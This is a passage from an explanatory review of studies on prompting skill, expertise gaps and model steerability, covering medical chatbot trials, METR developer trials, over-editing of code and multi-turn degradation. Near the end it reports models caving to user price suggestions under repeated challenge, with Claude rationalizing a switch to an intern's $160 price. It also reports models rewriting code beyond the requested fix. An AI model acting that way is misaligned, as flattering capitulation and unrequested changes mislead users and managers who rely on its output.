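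The journalists did use what they had learned. For example, the share who gave ChatGPT relevant context rose from 41% to 69%. They also rated their own expertise slightly higher. But the study had no untrained comparison group, and the researchers estimate that they would have needed 222 people to detect effects of the size they saw. The course may therefore have slightly improved or worsened the posts without the study detecting it.

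### Does it matter how fluent the request is?

Some people know exactly what they want but find it hard to express in English. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real Chinese-language requests for help with writing and had a model translate each into several English versions, which varied in the quality of their content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (including spelling and punctuation). They gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and had another model rate the answers on a five-point scale.

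A prompt that scored one point higher on one of these qualities, on a scale from 1 to 4, got an answer rated 0.04 to 0.14 points better. That is between a fifth and two thirds of the improvement from making the model ten times larger, which was about 0.21 points. If the relationship is linear, going from the worst to the best level on the most important quality would add about 0.42 points, as much as making the model 100 times larger. This is less than half a point on a five-point scale, and it matches such a large increase in size partly because size helped only modestly on these writing tasks.

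The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers, but they tended to mirror weak organization and limited vocabulary. Someone who asks in poor English for help with a cover letter may therefore get one that is spelled correctly but less well organized than the one a fluent writer would get.

It isn't clear how much of the effect comes from language alone. "Content", one of the two qualities most strongly linked to better answers, covers the relevance and depth of the ideas. For its lowest level, the translating model was told to make the ideas vague or off-topic, so some of the poor translations may have lost information that the answer needed. People who checked 100 translations rated them 4.13 out of 5 on average for preserving the meaning, so most of it survived, but not all. When Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of requests with similar meanings, better mechanics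 was still associated with better answers, but better grammar was associated with slightly worse ones.

The prompts also came from a model imitating weak English, and real learners make different mistakes. The researchers looked only at the first answer, although a real user could have asked again. They argue that having to ask again is itself a burden on people who are less fluent, which seems right even if the final result is as good.

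### Where the medical information got lost

A randomized trial that Andrew Bean and Adam Mahdi led at the University of Oxford shows how much can go wrong when people use a capable model. According to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, the researchers gave descriptions of medical cases to 1,298 people in the UK and asked them to identify the condition and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor. They randomly assigned each person to use either one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine. They also gave the full descriptions directly to the models.

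| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group. The equation from the first section, which separates a model's limits from the difficulty of reaching its best output, helps show why. People fell about 65 points short of a perfect score at identifying conditions and about 56 points short at choosing an action. If we treat the models' score with the full description as the best they could do, about 60 of the 65 points were lost between the user and the model. For choosing an action, only about 12 of the 56 points were lost this way, and the other 44 came from the models' own limits. Better communication could have helped people a great deal in identifying conditions, but much less in choosing an action.

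The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that about half of the mistakes seemed to come from users, who left out important symptoms or gave too little detail. One participant mentioned severe stomach pains but not where they were or how often they came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion, although the case described gallstones. Someone without medical training has little reason to know that the location matters. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) also reports that participants often didn't know what information the model needed.

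The chatbots also often mixed good and bad advice, and users had trouble telling which was which. A better prompt would not necessarily have prevented this, because a person could describe the symptoms well, receive the right diagnosis among several others and still choose the wrong one.

The researchers also found that small differences in wording could change the advice. Two participants with the same case told GPT-4o about a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told the first to rest in a dark room. The second had also written that the headache came on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o told them to go to the emergency room, referring to a "sudden, severe headache". Bean commented, "Very, very small words make very big differences," but the messages differed in medical content as well as in style. A good doctor would have asked the first participant how the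 headache began.

The participants were describing invented cases, and a Stanford researcher points out in the New York Times article, republished by The Star, that people might describe their own pain differently. The models are also old. OpenAI says, based on its own figures, that GPT-4o's successors answer health questions much better and are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question.

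*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five newer models with plain messages in the style of a patient and with a rigid format like that of a medical exam. The models judged the urgency of a case correctly 6.4 percentage points more often with the plain messages, which suggests that everyday language is not the main obstacle. But the researchers wrote those messages themselves, so the test can't show whether real patients would have included the same symptoms.

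### Do set phrases still work?

Much popular advice on prompting consists of phrases to add to any request. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested two of these on seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, with tasks such as essays and translations. When the request included a plea stressing how important it was to do well, other models preferred the result in 76.8% of blind comparisons, excluding ties. They also preferred work from a model told it was "world-class" to work from one told it was "skilled", in 61.2% of comparisons.

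These are large effects for a few words, though biases in the judging models may explain part of them. The plea made essays and reports longer and increased their use of rare words, and the judging models tended to favor longer texts. The plea also made translations more fluent, so length wasn't the only change.

Even when a plea for effort improves the output, it gives the user little control. In the toy formula from the first section, it changes the model's default but not the weight on the user's intention. The supporter and the opponent of the new tax would each still have to describe their view to bring an article closer to it.

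In practice, people often combine the two kinds of advice. *Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026) compared bare requests such as "Plan a vacation in Europe" with versions that added a role or rules, context and a format for the answer. The average score across ChatGPT, Claude and Grok rose from 5.67 to 7.50 out of 8. The evidence is weak, because the people who ran the prompts also scored the answers, and Ghosh didn't test the role separately from the context. The vacation plans probably improved because the longer prompt gave a budget, a travel style and food preferences, which a role alone would be unlikely to supply.

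### Do newer models need less prompting skill?

There is little direct evidence on this. None of these studies gave skilled and unskilled users both an older model and a current one, and the usage logs in the previous section can't separate the effect of how a request is written from the effect of the problem behind it. The results so far suggest that newer models produce better output from a poor prompt than older models did, but that a good prompt still improves the output.

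Jahani and colleagues give a theoretical reason why skill might matter less as models improve. They assume that quality approaches a ceiling as the model's capacity (θ), the user's skill (s) and the effort spent on the prompt increase, and that each unit of effort has a cost k. A user who chooses the best amount of effort then reaches a quality of

Q = 1 − k / (θ × s)

Suppose k is 0.05 and θ is 0.25. A user with a skill of 0.4 reaches a quality of 0.50, and one with a skill of 0.8 reaches 0.75. If θ doubles to 0.5, they reach 0.75 and 0.875, so the gap between them halves. The data partly fit this pattern. In both image experiments, the upgrade to DALL-E 3 improved the weakest results about twice as much as the strongest, and most of that difference came from the model rather than the prompts. But the equation assumes that the task has a ceiling, that skill is a single number, and that a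 better model can partly replace skill.

A better model can't supply information that only the user has. When Ma and colleagues ran their participants' prompts on o3-mini, a newer model than GPT-4o, the group that had learned to state requirements gained 23 points, compared with 19 on GPT-4o, while the other group gained 2 instead of 1. The correlation between the quality of the requirements and the quality of the output rose from 0.71 to 0.80. The newer model followed instructions more faithfully, so their content mattered more. Even o3-mini is now old, and this comparison needs repeating with current models.

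Newer models can make up for some missing details by asking questions, but it's unclear how much this helps. In Ghosh's small test, letting the model ask one to three questions before answering raised the average score to 6.67, which was still lower than when the request included the details from the start. Asking questions worked slightly better than including the details with Claude, but barely helped with Grok.

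Ma and colleagues also expect clarifying questions to help more with vague requests than with incomplete ones. If a user tells a model to "delete harmful content", the model can ask what counts as harmful. If the user forgets to say that the data must be anonymized, nothing in the request is unclear, so the model may leave the names in without asking.

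## Does AI assistance narrow the gap between experts and novices?

AI assistance often narrows the gap between strong and weak performers, mainly on short tasks that include all the information needed. In a 2025 experiment in Argentina, it closed about three quarters of the gap between people with more and less education. But in Kenya, AI advice helped the more successful entrepreneurs and hurt the less successful ones. Even where the gap narrows, novices may not have gained much control over the output, because they can catch up by pasting in an answer the model would have given anyone.

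### Where weaker performers gained most

The best-known result comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents at a business software company as it gradually introduced a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested replies, which agents could edit or ignore. Agents with access resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and the gain was 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents. The most skilled agents gained little, and the quality of their chats fell slightly.

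Other experiments from the same period found a similar pattern. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, summarize an experiment by Noy and Zhang (2023) with 444 college-educated professionals. ChatGPT improved the quality of their work by about 0.45 standard deviations and reduced the time they needed by about 0.83 standard deviations. Participants who started out weaker gained more.

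*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half worked on 18 small tasks around launching a new shoe, such as listing ideas and drafting a press release. Graders gave an average score of 4.4 out of 10 to consultants without AI, 5.7 to those with GPT-4, and 5.9 to those who also received an overview of prompting. According to Cruces and colleagues, consultants who scored in the bottom half on an initial task improved by about 43%, and those in the top half by about 17%.

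That comparison, between AI users' scores on the initial task and their scores on the later ones, probably exaggerates how much AI narrowed the gap. Some people in the bottom half just had a bad start and would have done better the second time even without AI (regression to the mean). Across all the consultants who worked on the shoe, with and without AI, a one-point lead on the initial task predicted a lead of only about 0.17 points later. Final scores also varied more among consultants with GPT-4 than among those without it (standard deviations of 0.61 and 0.45). AI may therefore have narrowed the gap between those who started strong and those who started weak while creating other gaps.

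In a larger experiment at the online retailer Alibaba, the best performers got worse. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 customer service agents with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in early 2024, a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. The researchers sorted the agents into fifths by their earlier customer ratings.

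| Agents' earlier ratings | Change in average rating (out of 5) | Change in share of dissatisfied customers |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | +0.81 | −21.5 points |
| Second fifth | +0.19 | −5.1 points |
| Middle fifth | +0.08 | −2.1 points |
| Fourth fifth | no clear change | no clear change |
| Highest fifth | −0.28 | +7.0 points |

Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted how top agents handled simultaneous chats. With it, these agents spent about 24% longer away from each chat, though the estimate is imprecise. Regression to the mean may also explain part of the pattern. The control group corrects for it only if the analysis lets each fifth of agents follow its own trend, but the paper's main equation uses a single trend for all agents.

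### Where stronger performers gained more

Cruces and colleagues also describe a field experiment by Otis and colleagues, who gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser. On average, it had no significant effect on revenues or profits, but entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing well gained and those whose businesses had been doing badly lost.

The results may differ from those in customer support because entrepreneurs have to define the problem themselves. A customer tells the support agent what is wrong, and the company has procedures for fixing it. A shopkeeper with falling sales has to work out what to ask, then decide which of several plausible suggestions suits the shop. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that the weaker entrepreneurs tended to do worse when they followed the AI's suggestions. The advice may have been reasonable in general but wrong for their businesses, and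 they may not have been able to tell.

Studies of programmers have produced conflicting results. Cruces and colleagues summarize three field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which Cui and colleagues found that a coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with larger effects for less experienced developers. Daniotti and colleagues (2026) used data on more than 160,000 developers and found gains concentrated among the experienced ones. The field experiments are less likely to be distorted by hidden differences between people who use AI and people who don't. But they cover particular workplaces and tools, so both results could be right.

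### METR's trials with experienced developers

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, tested how AI assistance affects experts. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. They defined each task before a random draw decided whether they could use AI for it, because developers with AI might otherwise have appeared more productive just by splitting the same work into more tasks.

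Most of the developers used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed AI had cut it by 20%.

Expertise seems to be part of the reason. Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed the developers more on issues they knew well. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and said it didn't use important unwritten knowledge about their projects. The trial shows that the AI tools of early 2025 could slow experts down on large projects they knew well, but it included no novices, so it can't show whether AI narrowed the gap between the two groups.

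That result no longer describes current tools. In August 2025, METR began a new trial with 57 developers, including 10 from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (95% confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect.

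METR considers even these estimates unreliable, and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and lower pay (50 dollars an hour, down from 150) probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it, and leaving out such tasks makes the estimated speedup too low.

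Asking people directly doesn't solve the problem. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the typical respondent reported producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI, depending on the question's wording. People with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains. They may have become better at using AI, or people who like AI may use it more and rate it more highly. METR's staff, who know how badly developers misjudged their speed in the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

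### A clearer test of the gap

Cruces and colleagues designed the Argentine experiment to measure the gap between people with more and less education. In late 2025, they gave 1,174 adults an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a business such as a cafeteria. Participants had to read a short report, diagnose the problem and propose a solution. A randomly chosen half had an assistant that ran on GPT-4.1 and had been given the report. The "lower-education" group had finished high school but completed less than half of a further degree, and the "higher-education" group had gone further.

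Without AI, the higher-education group scored 0.55 standard deviations above the lower-education group. AI raised scores by 0.83 standard deviations in the higher-education group and by 1.24 in the lower-education group, which reduced the gap to 0.14. The remaining gap could be due to chance.

Immediately afterwards, everyone answered questions about the same problem without the assistant. The gap was 0.30 standard deviations among people who had worked without AI and 0.20 among those who had used it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The lower-education group kept a small benefit of 0.17 standard deviations from having had the assistant. But AI narrowed the gap in submitted work much more clearly than the gap in what people could explain.

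### Why a narrower gap doesn't show who is in control

Very different kinds of assistance can produce the same narrowing. Suppose each person's score is a weighted average of the model's answer and what the person would have written alone, as in the toy formula from the first section. If the person's share is 0.25, a gap of 0.55 shrinks to 0.14, as it did in Argentina. On this account, scores depended mostly on the model's answer and little on who was asking.

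But an assistant that left every decision to the user and corrected the kinds of mistakes that less educated people make more often could also produce these numbers. A spellchecker, for example, narrows the gap between good and bad spellers without changing anyone's argument.

A test's maximum score can also hide a gap between experts and novices. Suppose a novice would score 4 out of 10 alone and an expert 7, and AI improves both answers by the equivalent of 6 points. Both would then score 10, even though the expert's answer is still better. Researchers can check for this by counting how many people score at or near the maximum. In Argentina, only 13% of the lower-education group and 21% of the higher-education group scored 9.75 or more with AI, so the maximum score can't explain most of the narrowing there.

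To test whether the quality of the output depends on what users type, researchers could give the model only the task instructions and grade its answer. If it scored as well as the assisted participants' answers, the users would have added little to the quality. In the Oxford medical trial described in the previous section, the models even did far better alone than with users.

### What people kept, and what they could do without AI

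Records of how much of the model's text people kept are more direct evidence of copying. In Argentina, 64% of the people who used the assistant pasted a complete AI-written text into their answer, and another 34% used part of one. Less educated participants were 10 percentage points more likely to paste the whole text. Both groups sent about three messages on average, but the more educated participants gave the assistant somewhat more detailed guidance.

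Users who keep all of the model's text may still have controlled the output, for example by specifying exactly what a letter should say. The number of words kept is therefore more informative alongside a record of what the user asked for. About two thirds of the Argentine users asked the assistant to draft the reply, which suggests that many of them were delegating.

Cruces and colleagues also compared people by how much of the task they asked the assistant to help with and how long they spent on it. Those who asked for a lot of help scored nearly two standard deviations above people who asked for little help and spent little time, regardless of how long they spent themselves. On later questions without AI, the heavy users who had spent longer on the task scored 0.73 standard deviations above the same group, but those who had spent less time scored only 0.07 above it. Participants chose how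 long to spend, so more motivated people may have both worked longer and remembered more.

Copying can't explain everything in the customer support study either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that during software outages, when agents got no suggestions, they were still more productive than they had been before they had the assistant. These gains were largest among agents who had followed its suggestions closely, so some of them had probably learned from what they copied.

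### What happens when the model is wrong

Tasks that the model gets wrong are a particularly good test, because people can't score well on them by just accepting its answer. The other half of the consultants had such a task. They had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet that looked complete and interviews that contained crucial corrections. Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed the case so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion if someone just gave it the materials and instructions.

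Without AI, 84% of the consultants chose the right brand. With GPT-4, 71% did, and among those who also received the overview of prompting, only 60% did. AI therefore misled about one in six of the consultants who would have been right without it, and more than a quarter in the group with the overview. Both figures are minimums, because AI must have misled more people if it also corrected some who would have been wrong. Graders who didn't know the correct answer rated the AI-assisted recommendations as more coherent, including the wrong ones.

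This result comes from one task, which the researchers chose because it would mislead a 2023 model, so it doesn't show how often AI misleads experts. But it does show that AI can improve experts' writing while making their decisions worse. If the researchers had measured only the quality of the writing, they would have concluded that AI helped.

The Alibaba data allow a rougher version of the same test. Ni and colleagues compared the issue behind each AI suggestion with the issue the agent recorded at the end of the chat. Agents in the lowest fifth used 40.4% of the suggestions that matched and 37.0% of those that didn't, while agents in the highest fifth used 19.7% and 15.5%. The weaker agents relied on AI more, but neither group was much better than the other at choosing when to. A mismatch doesn't always mean the suggestion was wrong, so agents may have chosen better than these figures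 suggest.

### Is working with AI a separate skill?

If AI reduces the importance of older skills, it may reward a new one. To look for it, Riedl and Weidmann used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. In its simplest form,

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 73% if their ability is one unit higher and 88% if it is two units higher. The method can give each person one ability score for working alone and another for working with AI. Two people might each solve half of the questions alone, but with AI the first might solve 73% and the second 88%. The second person is better at working with AI but no better at solving the problems alone. Because the method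 accounts for difficulty, getting easier questions with AI doesn't raise a person's score.

Riedl and Weidmann estimate that people improved by 23 percentage points with Llama-3.1-8B, only 6 points less than with GPT-4o, a much larger model. They also report that the quality of the AI's answers varied with how well users took its perspective at a given moment. If that holds among messages from the same user, stable traits such as intelligence can't fully explain the variation.

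However, a high score for working with AI doesn't necessarily show that the user controlled the output. The questions had correct answers, so someone could score very well by pasting each one into a reliable model and copying the reply. The score also depends on the model, and the people who work best with one model may not work best with its successor.

Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, found a similar split in a randomized experiment in which people taught themselves a technical subject. Access to a language model improved results on average. "AI Interaction Competence", the ability to draw out, filter and verify the model's answers, predicted who gained, but grades and prior knowledge did not. People who scored low on this competence gained little or did worse.

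Like other measures of skill with AI, this one may partly reflect knowing the subject well enough to know what there is to ask about. Giving participants a map of the subject's main concepts made their results less unequal.

There is less evidence on managing agents. METR (2026) used transcripts to estimate how much time seven of its technical staff saved on tasks they did with Claude Code in January 2026. The estimates ranged from factors of 1.5 to 13, and running several agents at once may have contributed to the higher ones. The person with the highest estimate may be an excellent manager of agents, or may have had tasks well suited to agents. To find out which, researchers would have to give several people the same tasks and agents, then change the agents and see whether the same people still saved the most time.

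### Which tasks still reward expertise?

Expertise seems to matter least when the instructions contain everything the model needs, the model is good at the task, and the user can hand in the answer almost unchanged. This was true of the business email in Argentina and many of the consultants' shoe tasks. Expertise matters more when people have to choose the problem, supply facts that nobody has written down, or notice that a convincing answer is wrong, as the Kenyan entrepreneurs and the consultants with the misleading spreadsheet had to.

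*Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement*, a meta-analysis of 44 studies, found that people did better on creative tasks with AI than without it (g = 0.54, 95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.81). The benefit was larger for non-experts than for experts, and on general creative tasks than in specialized fields. The average may be too high, because some studies with disappointing results seem to have gone unpublished.

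AI doesn't always help experts, even on tasks that reward expertise. METR's developers needed their knowledge to reject bad suggestions, but in early 2025 they would have finished sooner without AI. The more recent trial suggests that this slowdown has shrunk or disappeared, at least for some of them. Current models would probably also interpret the consultants' misleading spreadsheet correctly, so fewer tasks of that kind are likely to need an expert now than in 2023.

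## Does the model change what was asked and nothing else?

Models often change more than the user asked for. In a 2025 test of text rewriting, even the model with the fewest side effects typically changed a text about as much in unrequested ways as in the requested one. Newer models still rewrite working code when asked to fix a single bug, although telling them to keep the original reduces the unnecessary changes by about a third. Models also tend to lose track of instructions given over several messages, and a remark that the user didn't mean as an instruction can change their advice.

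### Overshooting and side effects

A model asked to make a text harder to read may also make it much longer. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measures this kind of error by treating each text as a point whose coordinates are its reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, each measured by computer on a scale from 0 to 1. A request is a target point, and the steering error is the distance between the target and the model's output.

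Let a be the change the user requested and b the change the model made, both measured from the original text. The distance the text moved in the requested direction is p = (a · b) / ‖a‖, where ‖a‖ is the size of the requested change. The steering error then splits into two parts at right angles to each other:

miscalibration = |p − ‖a‖|

side effect = √(‖b‖² − p²)

steering error = √(miscalibration² + side effect²)

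For example, a user asks for a change of (0.3, 0) in reading difficulty and length, and the model delivers (0.5, 0.2). On the study's scales, the user wants a text about three US school grades harder and gets one that is five grades harder and almost 290 words longer. The model overshot by 0.2 in difficulty and had a side effect of 0.2 in length, so the total error is √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28.

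Chang and colleagues report both parts as proportions, dividing miscalibration by the size of the requested change (0.2/0.3 = 0.67) and the side effect by the distance the text moved (0.2/0.54 = 0.37). A side-effect score of 0 means the text moved only along the requested line, and a score of 1 means it moved entirely at right angles to that line.

The researchers gave 2,048 rewriting requests to 16 models, including GPT-4.1, o3-mini, Llama 3.3 and versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. Each request named three of the four qualities and used "slightly" or "much" to indicate the size of each change. Llama 3.3 had the lowest median side-effect score, 0.718, which means that the text changed about as much in other directions as in the requested one. With four qualities, a change in a random direction would typically score about 0.91. Larger models were better at judging how much to change (median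 miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.455 between the small and large versions of Llama 3.1), but they had almost as many side effects as smaller ones.

These scores somewhat exaggerate how often models changed something the user hadn't mentioned. If a user asks for 0.3 more of two qualities and gets 0.5 more of one and 0.3 more of the other, the formula counts 0.14 as miscalibration and 0.14 as a side effect, although both qualities were requested. This probably happened often, since three of the four qualities were requested.

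But the models clearly did make unrequested changes. When asked to make a text harder to read, with no mention of formality, Llama 3.3 tended to make it more formal too. Its median steering error was also larger when a request went against this tendency, such as "harder to read but less formal" (0.535), than when the request was for both qualities to move in the same direction (0.404). A scientist who wants to explain a difficult idea in a chatty style may therefore have more trouble than one who wants a journal article.

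### What reduced the errors

Better prompts brought the amount of change closer to what was asked but did little to reduce side effects. For the small Llama 3.1, adding specific editing suggestions and removing the instruction to change nothing else cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. Perhaps that instruction had made the model change too little. None of the prompts tested came close to eliminating side effects.

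Generating several answers and keeping the one closest to the target worked better. With four attempts, the small Llama model's median steering error was 0.404, lower than the 0.429 that GPT-4.1 achieved with one. So the small model could produce better answers but rarely did. Each further doubling of attempts reduced the error by at most 0.031. The researchers knew the exact target and had a program to measure the distance to it, whereas a user would have to read and compare all the versions.

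The team then trained the small Llama model with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for outputs with a smaller steering error. This test used only reading difficulty and formality, and most requests named just one of them, so the averages below aren't comparable with the earlier figures.

| | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, one answer | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
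| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| After training, one answer | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training greatly improved calibration but slightly increased side effects. The untrained model's side-effect score was low partly because it returned the text unchanged in 13% of cases, and unchanged text has no side effects. Rewarding the model only for avoiding side effects lowered the side-effect score to 0.025 but raised miscalibration to 1.463.

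The trained model also satisfied the measurements in ways a user might not like. The formality score depends on parts of speech, so a request for a less formal news story added phrases such as "totally getting roasted" and more than tripled the share of adverbs. The extra words lengthened the sentences and raised the reading level from grade 9.9 to 12.6.

### Do newer models leave the rest alone?

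Code is good for testing this because researchers can plant a bug in a working program and know exactly how small the repair should be. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) did this with 400 short Python functions and tested recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It counted how many words and symbols each successful repair changed beyond the minimum.

On average, this excess was 19.5% of the function. In one case, changing a single line would have fixed the bug, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, mostly to check for problems that no test covered. GPT-5.5, at its high reasoning setting, fixed 82% of the bugs, but its excess was more than four times that of Opus 4.7. Of the most heavily rewritten functions, about 64% gained broad new checks or fallbacks, and about 35% returned or did something different.

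Someone has to review the extra checks, though some programmers might welcome them. Three experienced developers compared pairs of repairs and nearly always found the one with fewer unnecessary changes easier to review. A separate audit of large rewrites classified about 82% of the clear cases as unnecessary and the rest as valid alternative fixes.

When Zhu and colleagues added a short instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible, the models' average excess fell to 13.1%, and the share of bugs fixed rose by 2.3 percentage points. GPT-5.5's excess nearly halved, from 29.9% to 15.9%. Opus 4.7's excess barely changed because its edits were already small.

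Chang and colleagues had little success with a similar instruction, perhaps because their task was different. A programmer can fix one line and leave the others alone, but making a paragraph harder to read means changing words that also determine its formality and length. Chang and colleagues also used older models, so we can't tell from the two studies how much of the difference comes from the task.

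Training can reduce unnecessary edits too. Zhu and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model with a reward for working repairs and a penalty for excess changes. On kinds of bugs it hadn't seen in training, the excess was 5.0%, compared with 18.9% when they rewarded only correctness. The model also fixed slightly more bugs.

Unrequested changes can add up when a user has a model edit the same document repeatedly. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) simulated long editing jobs in 52 fields, from crystallography to music notation. After 20 interactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. The errors were rare but severe, so a user who finds nothing wrong in the first few edits may stop checking too soon.

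### What happens when instructions arrive over several messages?

People often don't state everything they want at the start. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested how models handle this by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. A second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The tests covered 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, with tasks including programming, database queries, arithmetic and summaries.

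In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but two melt every 15 minutes. The answer is five hours, because he gains only 12 an hour. In the split version, the melting came up in the last message, so a model that had already answered "three hours" had to abandon that answer.

Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions came in pieces. The models kept 95% of their performance when they received all the pieces in one message, so the drop came mostly from spreading the instructions over several messages rather than from rewording them. The scoring even favored the split version, since a conversation counted as a success as soon as the model gave one correct answer. According to Laban and colleagues, the models tended to answer too early, fill gaps with wrong assumptions and then rely too much on their earlier answers. They also gave too little weight to messages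 in the middle.

The main change was in consistency. The researchers ran each instruction ten times and compared good runs (the 90th percentile) with bad ones (the 10th). Scores in good runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. So a user who gives the same information in the same order twice might get what they want only once.

Repeating the instructions recovered some of the loss. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 when it received the whole instruction at once and 59.1 when it received the instruction in pieces over several messages. Repeating all the earlier pieces in each message raised the score to 65.3, and restating everything once at the end raised it to 76.6. Laban and colleagues recommend asking the model to list all the requirements so far, then pasting that list into a new conversation.

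Newer models still have this problem, but less severely. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports an average drop of 33% in tests by Laban's team, though some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) repeated the experiment with models that could look up documents, and at least one kept nearly all of its performance. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), extra training recovered 75 to 100% of the loss, though the smallest model got worse at handling complete instructions. The problem therefore seems to come from training, and developers can probably fix much of it.

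It's less clear how much real users lose. Laban and colleagues think their figures are underestimates, because real people change their minds and don't always supply everything the model needs. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) counters that the simulated users were unusually passive and never corrected the model's wrong assumptions. Both points are reasonable. A person who sees "three hours" might reply that the snowballs are melting, but someone who doesn't know the answer may not notice that the model ignored the melting.

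*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions, and GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 for the first answer to 59.0 for later ones. But follow-up questions may be harder than the first, so this is weaker evidence that the conversation itself caused the drop.

A model can also break earlier work while carrying out a later request. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six models worked through 542 programming tasks, with requirements added over eight turns. Depending on the model, 40 to 73% of the tasks lost some behaviour that had previously been correct, and later turns rarely restored it. A user who tested only the newest feature would miss these losses. Requests to handle errors or accept more kinds of input were especially likely to cause them.

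### When a passing remark changes the answer

A model can also change its answer when the user didn't want a change and only meant to provide background or check the reasoning. Cohen and Hage-Youssef collected more than 350,000 price recommendations for a premium T-shirt from two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*. The models received a description of the shirt, its costs and competitors' prices. When given no suggestion, Claude recommended $63.71 on average and GPT recommended $56.97.

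The researchers then added a sentence saying that someone, such as an intern, a manager or the consulting firm McKinsey, had suggested a particular price. When the suggestion was $78, Claude's average rose by $6.41, about 45% of the way to the suggested price. When it was $70, GPT's average rose by $11.42, about 88% of the way. This resembles anchoring in people, which a later section discusses. Both models mostly ignored absurd prices. A suggestion of $1,000 raised Claude's average by 48 cents and GPT's by $5.55.

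The source of the suggestion mattered too. Claude lowered its price by $2.66 when an intern suggested $52 and by $7.92 when McKinsey suggested the same figure. The larger change may be sensible, since a consulting firm's estimate could contain real information, but it's harder to defend if the user wanted an independent second opinion.

In another version, the models gave their own price before receiving the suggestion. The user then asked, "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" and named the suggested price and its source. If the model didn't adopt it, the user repeated the challenge up to four more times, with increasing insistence. The table shows how often the models adopted exactly the suggested price.

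| Model and suggested price | Suggested before the answer | After one challenge | After up to five challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, $78 | 14.8% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Claude, $100 | 0.1% | 63.6% | 99.3% |
| Claude, $160 | 0% | 12.6% | 83.4% |
| Claude, $10 | 0% | 0% | 13.0% |
| GPT, $70 | 7.0% | 32.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT, $90 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| GPT, $160 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Claude usually adopted a suggested price immediately if it was plausible. In one conversation, it first recommended $48 as a competitive price for a mid-range shirt. When told that an intern had suggested $160, it switched to that price and argued that the shirt belonged in the luxury category. The product description hadn't changed, and a manager who saw only the second answer would have no reason to suspect that the price came from the intern. Claude was much more resistant to $10, which was less than the shirt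 cost to make.

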